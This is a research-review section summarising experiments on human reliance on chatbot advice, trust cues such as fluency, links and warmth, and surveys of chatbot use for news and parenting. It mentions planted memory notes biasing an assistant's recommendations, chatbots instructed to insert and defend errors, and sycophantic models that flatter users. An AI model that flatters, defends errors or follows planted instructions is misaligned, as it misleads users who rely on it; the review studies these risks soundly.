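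Asking a second assistant is a good check against a planted note, because the note is saved only in the first one. It is a weaker check against false web pages, because both assistants may read them, as ChatGPT and Gemini did with Germain's hot-dog article. For a game, the parent could instead look at the age-rating organisation's website and the game's own chat and spending settings, which don't depend on what an assistant has saved or retrieved.

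## Experiments on how often people follow chatbot advice

The experiments on steered chatbots measured what happens when a chatbot argues for something. Unsteered chatbots also give people wrong answers, so it matters how often people accept an answer just because a chatbot gave it. Recent experiments have found very different rates, partly because researchers define "following" advice differently.

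### Three measures of reliance

In the simplest measure, researchers make an assistant give a wrong answer on purpose and count how often people submit it as their own. This count also includes people who would have made the same mistake without help.

Switching is a stricter measure. People answer a question, get advice and answer again, and researchers count how many of those who initially disagreed with the adviser changed to its answer. Some would have changed without the advice, since people who are guessing may guess differently the second time.

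When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people moved. The weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a business owner plans to put 10% of the company's reserves into cryptocurrency, an assistant recommends 50%, and the owner settles on 20%. The owner has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the owner ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight can't be calculated when the advice matches the original plan, because the formula would divide by zero. If the assistant had recommended 10%, an owner who followed the advice would look the same as one who ignored it.

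A high score on any of these measures doesn't necessarily show overreliance, because the advice people accept may be correct. Suppose an assistant answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and its user would get 60 right alone. A user who accepts every answer follows all of the wrong advice, but gets 35 more questions right than they would alone. They could do better only by spotting wrong answers. It is therefore useful to compare how often people follow correct advice with how often they follow wrong advice.

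### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports this comparison from experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

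Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 worked alone and 238 had a GPT-4o chat window that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

When people opened the chat, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They opened it for 54.4% of the puzzles with correct advice and 52.8% of those with wrong advice. Across all puzzles with wrong advice, people therefore opened the chat and followed the advice about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). The 79.8% figure is more relevant to a parent who has already asked a chatbot about a game, while the 42% figure is a better guide to how a faulty assistant would affect everyone who has access to it.

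Even among people who opened the chat, 79.8% overstates how many answers the chatbot changed, because its wrong answers were ones that people often give on their own. The effect on accuracy is more informative:

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with correct advice | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with wrong advice | 31.5% |

Wrong advice reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If it only affected answers to puzzles where people opened the chat, it reduced accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is a large effect, but much smaller than one might expect from the 79.8% figure.

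Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their accuracy rose much less, from about 46% to 51% if correct and wrong advice were equally common. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident.

Participants had some reason to trust the chatbot, since many had probably seen ChatGPT solve harder problems than these. An assistant that gets half of such puzzles wrong would be unusual, and people who knew theirs was this unreliable might check its answers more carefully.

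### What money and feedback change

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. When people in this group opened the chat and got wrong advice, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good answers from bad ones. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the group received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

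#### Money

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied the money separately. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

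In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without access to AI and 6% with it. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Some participants in that experiment earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. With these payments, people who had access to AI consulted it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, down from 5.44, and got 17% right instead of 10%. They still declined only 2% of the questions. In another experiment, where the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI declined 8%, compared with 41% for those without it.

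With these payments, participants gain money on average by answering whenever their chance of being right, p, is above 50%, because 0.10p − 0.10(1 − p) is then positive. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that number is a percentage chance, most of them had good reason to answer, given what they believed. Their mistake was believing that the AI was probably right, and paying for accuracy doesn't correct that belief.

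#### Feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied feedback without paying participants for correct answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular option, and answered those five again.

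In the third experiment, 203 people discussed the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some people and always wrong for others. The fifth conversation was about the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong option. The table shows how many people switched to that option.

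| Feedback after each conversation | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to distrust a chatbot that kept getting things wrong. Without it, four wrong answers in a row did not make them measurably more cautious about the fifth. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.)

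Feedback also seems to have made people more vulnerable to an error from a chatbot that had been right until then. This could matter for a parent whose assistant has reliably helped with recipes and homework but has a planted note about one game publisher.

Few people get feedback this quickly outside an experiment. The business owner may not find out that the advice was bad until the market falls, and a parent may never learn that an answer left out the fact that a game has open chat.

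### What people do when they accept errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks more typical of chatbot use than puzzles with a single correct answer. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

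Liu and colleagues instructed a chatbot based on GPT-4 to include plausible errors and to defend them if anyone objected. In the article task, for example, it wrote that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particulates. In the travel task, it gave wrong admission prices and recommended places that weren't in Copenhagen. For these two tasks, they measured overreliance as the share of these errors that ended up in a person's final work. For the survival task, they compared people's rankings with and without the chatbot.

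They then divided the recordings into periods of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar sequences of actions and checked which groups had unusually high or low overreliance. Five patterns stood out:

- **Copying:** In the travel task, people who accepted more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who accepted fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
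- **Reading the task first:** People who spent time reading the article or travel task before they turned to the chatbot tended to accept fewer errors.
- **Going back to the chatbot:** In the survival task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked. Others read it once and then finished the ranking themselves.
- **Editing:** People who accepted fewer errors in the article task made small changes to particular words and sentences, while those who accepted more moved large blocks of text.
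- **Hesitating:** Some people who ended up with high overreliance in the survival task had paused and questioned the chatbot. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it "and it convinced me".

The last pattern suggests that doubting a wrong answer isn't enough to avoid being misled if people raise their doubts with the chatbot that gave it. But this pattern comes from only nine participants, and the chatbot had instructions not to back down. A chatbot without such instructions might have admitted the mistake.

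The other patterns are correlations too. Heavy copying may let errors through, or people who don't care about the task may both copy more and check less. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers had told them to use the chatbot and take the work seriously or risk lower pay. Some of the copying may therefore reflect time pressure or a wish to follow instructions.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once. Eight people carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it.

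The task descriptions may have encouraged participants to follow the chatbot's advice. In the password task, for example, they were told to create a password based on that advice. Participants also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. They were less willing to trust advice that conflicted with what they already knew, such as a suggestion to turn off the automatic screen lock.

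### Personal advice and what people said they did

The largest study of advice about people's own lives is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

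In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same. The chatbot gave advice in those conversations too, so the 16-point difference is between personal advice and hobby advice. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how many people would have made the same changes without one. For example, someone who already planned to exercise more may follow a chatbot's advice to do so, but might have exercised more anyway.

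Luettgau and colleagues also relied on what participants reported, and participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The 75.6% figure is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than the answers people submitted in the puzzle experiments, although it concerns decisions that mattered more to the people making them.

#### More serious problems and higher stakes

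The researchers found no clear relationship between the stakes of the advice and how often people said they followed it. They had an AI model rate the stakes by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the advice was. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice.

People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems and least likely to follow it about very serious ones, but even then 62% said they followed it.

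These results are correlations, because the researchers couldn't ethically assign people serious problems at random. Most people also raised fairly low-stakes issues. The study is reasonable evidence that people don't become much more cautious as the stakes rise within this range, but weak evidence of how they would treat advice to invest all of a company's reserves.

People who followed the advice weren't necessarily relying on it too much, either. The researchers reviewed the chatbot's messages and judged that only 0.09% might contain harmful advice, and a filter had replaced those before anyone saw them.

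#### No lasting benefit over talking about hobbies

People who discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, both groups' well-being had changed by about the same amount, so personal advice had no measurable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies.

People who said they followed the advice had improved more than those who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Giving the chatbot access to someone's personal details raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher than without those details, but no higher than in the hobby group.

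### Advice that people trusted but did not follow

In Maier and colleagues' experiment on sharing a £97 prize with charity, people preferred the chatbot's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice reliably changed donations. The 572 participants, who included the human advisers, rated the chatbot 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness on average, and the humans 4.35.

The chatbot's true effect on the average donation could be anywhere from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, so the result is good evidence against a very large effect but not against a small one.

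The chatbot had little opportunity to change people's minds because it mostly agreed with them. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged a plan. The amount people named before the conversation strongly predicted their final donation. Someone who planned to give £30 and heard that this was a thoughtful choice could trust the adviser completely and still give £30.

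The experiment therefore shows that high ratings don't guarantee a change in behaviour, but it isn't a strong test of whether people would resist a chatbot that disagreed with them.

### Why some effects are so much larger than others

Donations stayed the same while other experiments found large effects, but the use of real money doesn't explain the difference. The people who chose the worse fund on a steered chatbot's advice were also making decisions that affected their pay.

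Lacking a firm answer of their own probably explains more. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the final conversation was about a question people had little confidence in answering. Nobody got feedback, and about 89% switched to the chatbot's answer. In the third experiment, people had answered the final question correctly with 95% confidence on average, and between 38% and 48% of those without feedback switched. Film details and unfamiliar puzzles are more like the questions in the second experiment, while a donation is more like those in the third because most people start with a view of their own.

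Confidence doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, people were about 90% confident in their first answers to the final question. When the chatbot argued for the wrong option, 63% still switched to it.

Difficulty matters partly because a person who can't work out a puzzle also can't easily tell whether the chatbot's explanation is sound. A decision about a donation has no correct answer, so the chatbot couldn't settle it by appearing to have one.

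Chatbots can have a much larger effect when they are instructed to persuade people. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, this instruction more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Arguments also made a difference in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, where 42% of people switched to the wrong answer when the chatbot discussed the final question, compared with 17% when they saw only a message stating which answer was supposedly correct.

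Giving advisers a goal may also help explain why chatbots outperformed humans in one experiment but not in another. Jones and colleagues told both kinds of adviser which answer to argue for, and people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. These figures include questions where people had agreed from the start. Maier and colleagues gave neither kind of adviser a side to argue for, and the chatbots and humans suggested similar donations.

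But people can follow wrong advice even when the chatbot has no instructions to persuade them. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments came with only a short explanation, and in one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the wrong answers appeared on the screen without anyone asking for them. A parent who asks about an unfamiliar game is in a similar position because they have no answer of their own. A business owner with a firm limit on how much to invest should be harder to influence, especially if the assistant agrees with the plan.

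## Why people trust chatbot answers: the explanations tested

People often accept a chatbot's answer when they have no firm answer of their own, but that doesn't explain why they believe it. They may believe it because checking takes effort and the chatbot is usually right. They may also believe it because its text is fluent, it gives explanations and links, it is friendly, it agrees with them, or they think machines are impartial. Several of these explanations can be true of the same person, and experiments support some much better than others.

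### Checking takes effort and the assistant is usually right

Accepting an answer without checking it can be perfectly sensible. Checking pays when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss that checking would avoid and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two films is shorter (all the numbers here are invented). The answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a wrong answer would make the evening about £1 worse, and looking it up takes a minute, which they value at 20p. Checking would save them 5p on average (0.05 × £1), so it isn't worth the time. Now suppose the same person asks where to invest £20,000. A bad recommendation would cost them £3,000, and they could detect it with five hours of reading, which they value at £60. With the same 5% chance of an error, checking would save them £150 on average, so they should check.

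The rule fails when an assistant is biased on only one subject, because the user doesn't know p and has to estimate it from experience. A user who has asked 300 questions about recipes, homework and travel and found three wrong answers would estimate p at 1%. At that rate, checking the answer to the investment question has an expected saving of £30, which is less than the £60 it costs. But if a planted note makes the assistant's investment advice wrong half the time, the true expected saving is £1,500. Discovering one bad investment tip would raise the estimate to only 1.3%, or four errors in 300 answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns of a similar problem, an "illusion of universal competence" that hides a chatbot's weaknesses in particular subjects.

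The rule also assumes that a check would find the error. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that quick checks often don't. In its main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half of its answers came with links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

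Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Those who opened one spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, they got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. If the links caused that difference, opening one led to about 13 more right answers for every 100 that Theta got wrong. A check that weak would reduce the expected saving on the investment from £150 to about £20, although five hours of reading should catch far more errors than a minute with a link.

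#### Whether people follow the rule

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did when they could freely check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and paid them 10p for each one they answered. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

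Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere. Participants were more likely to visit a website when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, as the rule would predict, but their suspicions did not reliably identify wrong answers. People who doubted the chatbot's wrong answers also tended to reject its correct ones.

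The experiment is only a partial test of the rule because every question was worth the same 10p. It can't show whether the 63 people who never checked an answer would have checked before investing £20,000. The search button and the tracking extension may also have encouraged more checking than usual. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts less than people without it, and did worse.

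Effort is therefore a good explanation for why many people don't check chatbot answers, but few seem to weigh it for each question. People appear to decide how much they trust chatbots in general and then act on that.

### Fluent text seems competent

If people judge an answer by how well it reads, they should rate a chatbot's text highly even when they don't know who wrote it. Leslie-Miller and colleagues at the University of Kansas tested this in their study of children's healthcare. In it, 116 parents rated texts on subjects such as infant sleep training and nutrition without knowing which were by ChatGPT and which were by health professionals.

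The parents often couldn't tell ChatGPT's texts from the professionals' texts, according to *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information* (Lynch, 2024). Where their ratings differed significantly, they found ChatGPT's texts more trustworthy, accurate and reliable. Lynch summarises this as parents trusting AI more than professionals when the author is unknown, which is a little too strong because many of the ratings did not differ. The researchers began the work just after ChatGPT's launch and prompted it carefully, so the texts may not resemble what a parent gets from a hurried question today.

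A more recent experiment, reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), tested how people rate advice when they are told its source. In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 American adults health advice for fictional patients and attributed it to a human nurse, to ChatGPT or to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. On a five-point scale, people rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.21 when it was attributed to ChatGPT and 3.13 when it was attributed to the AI nurse.

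These results are compatible with the Kansas study. The Kansas parents compared different texts without labels, while Landrum and colleagues changed the label on the advice. Together, the studies suggest that people trust chatbot answers because of what the answers look like, despite knowing they come from an AI. The charity experiment by Maier and colleagues fits this explanation, since people rated advice written by a chatbot well above advice written by other participants.

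Landrum and colleagues also found that plausibility mattered about as much as the source. All the advice was accurate, but some of it went against common expectations, such as recommending full-fat dairy to someone with high cholesterol. People rated the expected advice at 3.46 and the surprising advice at 3.12. The gap was more than twice as large for a patient with chest discomfort as for one asking about diet. This could make parents more likely to trust a biased answer that a popular game is fine, because those who have seen other children play it probably expect that answer.

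The experiment with Theta provides the best evidence that good writing can hide an error. ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer to each question and another for the wrong answer, and participants rated how well each response justified its answer. When the responses had no links, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

But none of these studies compared polished and clumsy versions of the same answer. ChatGPT's texts may also have been better organised, more detailed or closer to what readers wanted to know. Fluency probably contributes to trust, but its separate effect is unknown.

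### Explanations, links and stated doubts

Each participant in the Theta experiment saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without links. The table shows how often they submitted the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
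| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the wrong answers were often more tempting. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so people trusted Theta more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 percentage points. When Theta gave both an explanation and links, the explanation cancelled most of the links' protection against wrong answers.

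Explanations also made people less curious. About 28% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask when Theta gave an explanation, compared with 65% to 71% when it gave neither an explanation nor links. A follow-up question may be the only way for people to learn that an answer left something out.

A few of the explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't, so some people noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the answer.

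#### Links that nobody opens

Links can increase trust even when they are useless. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on public affairs, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Some people saw answers with references and others saw answers without them. References increased trust in the answer and willingness to share it, and by just as much when the links were broken or the references invented.

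The two experiments are compatible because Li and Aral asked how much people trusted an answer, while *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* recorded which answer they submitted. Seeing a reference seems to reassure people, and good links also let the minority who open them find mistakes. In Li and Aral's experiment, references clearly increased trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in those about gun control, immigration or vaccines.

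Neither experiment tested a working link to a one-sided source, such as a game publisher's own guide for parents. Opening such a link could make a parent more confident without making them better informed.

#### What happens when the chatbot admits doubt

If confident wording makes people trust an answer, showing doubt should reduce their trust. Li and Aral tested this by highlighting in orange the passages where the AI was supposedly unsure. Trust fell, but it also fell, by less, when the same answer had green highlighting on passages where the AI was supposedly confident. Highlighting therefore seems to have reminded people that the answer might be wrong, without making them trust the confident passages more.

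This experiment measured trust and willingness to share, so it can't show whether highlighting leads people to reject more wrong answers. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people relied less on a chatbot's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. This would help little against deliberate steering, because someone who instructs a chatbot to promote a product has no reason to make it sound unsure about that product.

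### A friendly manner and the feeling of being understood

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether warmth makes people accept more errors. They randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the subject further.

When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer. Yet they weren't measurably less accurate, and they checked other sources about as often. They could agree with the chatbot more without scoring worse because each question had three wrong options, so someone who would have picked a different wrong option could switch to the chatbot's.

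The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Warmth made a significant difference to agreement with wrong answers (p = 0.03) but not to agreement overall. People also saw only a modest difference between the chatbots, rating the warm one 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those seven disliked its manner. Yazan and colleagues think warmth influences people without their noticing. They cite another experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse.

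A chatbot can also seem to understand its user, and this may matter more than cheerfulness. Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as renting a flat or arranging dinner for friends. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. In one task, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves. A faulty recommendation could respect that preference and still miss the deadline.

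People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were particularly likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey question about trust would not have shown the effect.

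The recommendations matched the preferences of people who had answered questions, so better advice may explain some of their satisfaction. But it doesn't justify accepting a recommendation that broke one of the requirements. It is reasonable for an assistant to ask a child's age and favourite hobbies before recommending a game, though the questions could make a parent less cautious in the same way.

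### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a better-supported explanation than warmth. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models approved of a user's actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The responses either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done.

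After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated their trust in the chatbot nearly half a point higher on a seven-point scale and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives companies little reason to make their models less agreeable.

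People may have trusted the approving chatbot more partly because they disliked being criticized by the other one. There was no neutral version for comparison because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In one experiment, the researchers separately varied how friendly the chatbot's style was, and this had no significant effect on how right people felt they were. This also suggests that what a chatbot says about its user matters more than its tone.

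Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured how flattery from a chatbot affected students' work. They asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the flattering one. The 4.8% improvement could be due to chance.

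The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Of those 17, twelve saw no difference between the chatbots and five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or tone. With so few students, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten. The students did feel that they had improved the program more with the correcting chatbot and that it had offered more alternative ideas. But most did not connect this with how much each chatbot agreed with them, and some blamed their own prompts.

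Knowing about sycophancy didn't seem to help much. Half of the students described everyday chatbots that had changed their answers to keep agreeing with them. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, said in HealthDay News' *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but not how the flattery affects them.

The study by Bo and colleagues shows that people may keep trusting a chatbot when its flattery harms them, but because the ratings were equal, it doesn't establish that flattery increases trust.

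Sycophancy can strengthen a planted bias or work against it. If a business owner already likes cryptocurrency, a sycophantic assistant would agree, and a planted note promoting a crypto platform would add to the encouragement. If a parent writes that a game sounds dangerous, the assistant would agree with that too, even if a planted note from the publisher recommends the game.

### The belief that machines are impartial

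People may also trust a chatbot because they think it has no prejudices or interests of its own. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites several studies in which people saw AI systems as more objective than humans, and argues that an encyclopedic tone and references to "studies" reinforce this impression.

In a test by Landrum and colleagues, one of the fictional patients asked whether to freeze her eggs, and the advice was neutral or leaned towards conservative or liberal values. The researchers predicted that people would see less political bias in the advice when it came from an AI than when it came from a nurse, but they found no significant difference.

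This is weaker evidence against the idea than it looks. Readers most often rated the advice as not politically biased at all, so the AI could hardly have been rated less biased than the nurse. The scale also ran from strong conservative bias through no bias to strong progressive bias. If half the readers saw bias in one direction and half in the other, the average would be the same as if nobody had seen any.

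Other experiments give little support to the idea that people prefer AI because they see it as impartial. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the integrity of the supposed human more, by about a point on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral found that people trusted identical search information less when they believed an AI had produced it, although that result did not hold up in one of their statistical checks. If people generally saw machines as impartial and valued that, the AI label should have raised trust.

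A narrower version of this explanation has some support. In the same experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But people may have called an adviser objective because it agreed with them. HealthDay News reports that participants described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective equally often, so they were poor at telling whether an adviser was impartial.

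None of these experiments included questions about commercial motives. A parent or an investor might know that chatbots can lean politically and still not suspect that one is promoting a company. Few people noticed the sponsored books, which is consistent with that but doesn't show what they believed about the chatbot's motives.

### Which explanations apply to the parent, the news reader and the investor

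The Kansas study is the most relevant to the parent because it is the only one of these experiments that tested parents. It supports the idea that a chatbot's text can seem as competent as an expert's, but it covered health, where a parent may already know what good advice sounds like. Games should be harder for many parents to judge. The effort of checking surely matters too, since a parent may ask about dozens of games, videos and apps. It is plausible, but not shown, that an assistant's questions about the child would make its answer more persuasive, because Zheng and colleagues tested shopping, travel and housing.

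The evidence on links applies most directly to the news reader. Li and Aral used real AI search answers and questions about public affairs, and found that people who trusted the answers more spent less time on them. A row of links to one newspaper could therefore reassure a reader who never opens them. Flattery is less likely to explain trust when someone only asks for the day's headlines, because the question contains no opinion to agree with. It is a more plausible explanation when the reader asks whether a politician they dislike is lying.

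An investor has the most to gain from checking, but the £20,000 example shows how they could still decide not to because the chatbot had a good record on other subjects. The experiment with the extroverted financial adviser is direct evidence that an adviser's manner affects trust in investment advice. Flattery could explain why a business owner with a favourite coin trusts the chatbot, but the experiments on flattery concerned personal conflicts and computer programs. Investors may also trust the chatbot because they believe it earns no commission. An experimenter could test this by asking them what they think the chatbot's maker gains from each recommendation.

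## Surveys of who asks chatbots and how far they say they trust them

Surveys from 2026 suggest that only a small share of people so far ask chatbots about news, and that many more ask about parenting and investing. None of the surveys covered the exact questions in Microsoft's scenarios.

### How many people get news from chatbots

The broadest figures come from a yearly survey of news habits in dozens of countries by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which is part of that survey, found that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called them their main source. Use was highest in the youngest age group (17%) and lowest in the oldest (5%). People who follow the news closely also used chatbots more, so many of those who might get a biased answer also see plenty of other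 reporting.

Only 35% of users, or 3 or 4 of every 100 people surveyed, asked chatbots for the latest news, while 42% of users asked follow-up questions about a story. A third asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was. A planted note calling one outlet the most trustworthy could directly bias the chatbot's answer about reliability.

The polling company YouGov ran the survey online in January and February 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, such a sample has no conventional margin of error, and the institute does not usually treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningful. The rise from 7% to 10% is only just above that threshold. Online samples also tend to overstate online habits. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the respondents represent only younger English speakers.

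Google, which makes Gemini, has been the survey's main sponsor for years. Google and its subsidiary YouTube are paying $2.16 million to extend their support to August 2027, according to the Reuters Institute's *Google, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*. Other sponsors include BBC News and Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The institute describes the survey as an independent academic study.

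An American survey found similarly low use. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, while 75% never did. Pew surveyed 5,153 members of its standing panel in August 2025.

#### How often users say they click

In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked about clicking, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, and 9% used chatbots for news. So about 44% of those users (4 ÷ 9) said they always or often click through. Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

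The figures for search engines (19%) and social media (17%) also include people who don't use them for news. The figures show that chatbots send fewer regular readers to news sites, but not that an individual chatbot user is less willing to click.

Among chatbot users who did click, 51% did so for more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to click to verify the news or find out more about the source. The institute suggests that doubt or curiosity about accuracy may prompt these clicks. If so, a one-sided answer with no false statements would give people little reason to click.

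### How many parents ask for help

In April 2026 Lurie Children's, a children's hospital in Chicago, surveyed 1,004 American parents for *AI and Parenting*. Of these parents, 81% had used AI to help with parenting. Among those users, 43% used it weekly and another 15% daily. The most common uses were health or medical information (53%), meal planning (49%), advice on behaviour (43%), homework (42%) and planning activities (37%). Games are not among these five, so we can't tell from the survey how many parents ask whether a game is safe.

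Parents were most hesitant to rely on AI for advice on discipline (50%), health (38%) and emotional guidance (37%). Health is near the top of both lists, but the parents who use AI for it may not be the ones who hesitate. Nearly a third (31%) had at some point followed AI advice over their own instincts. Doing so isn't necessarily overreliance, because a parent's first instinct can be wrong.

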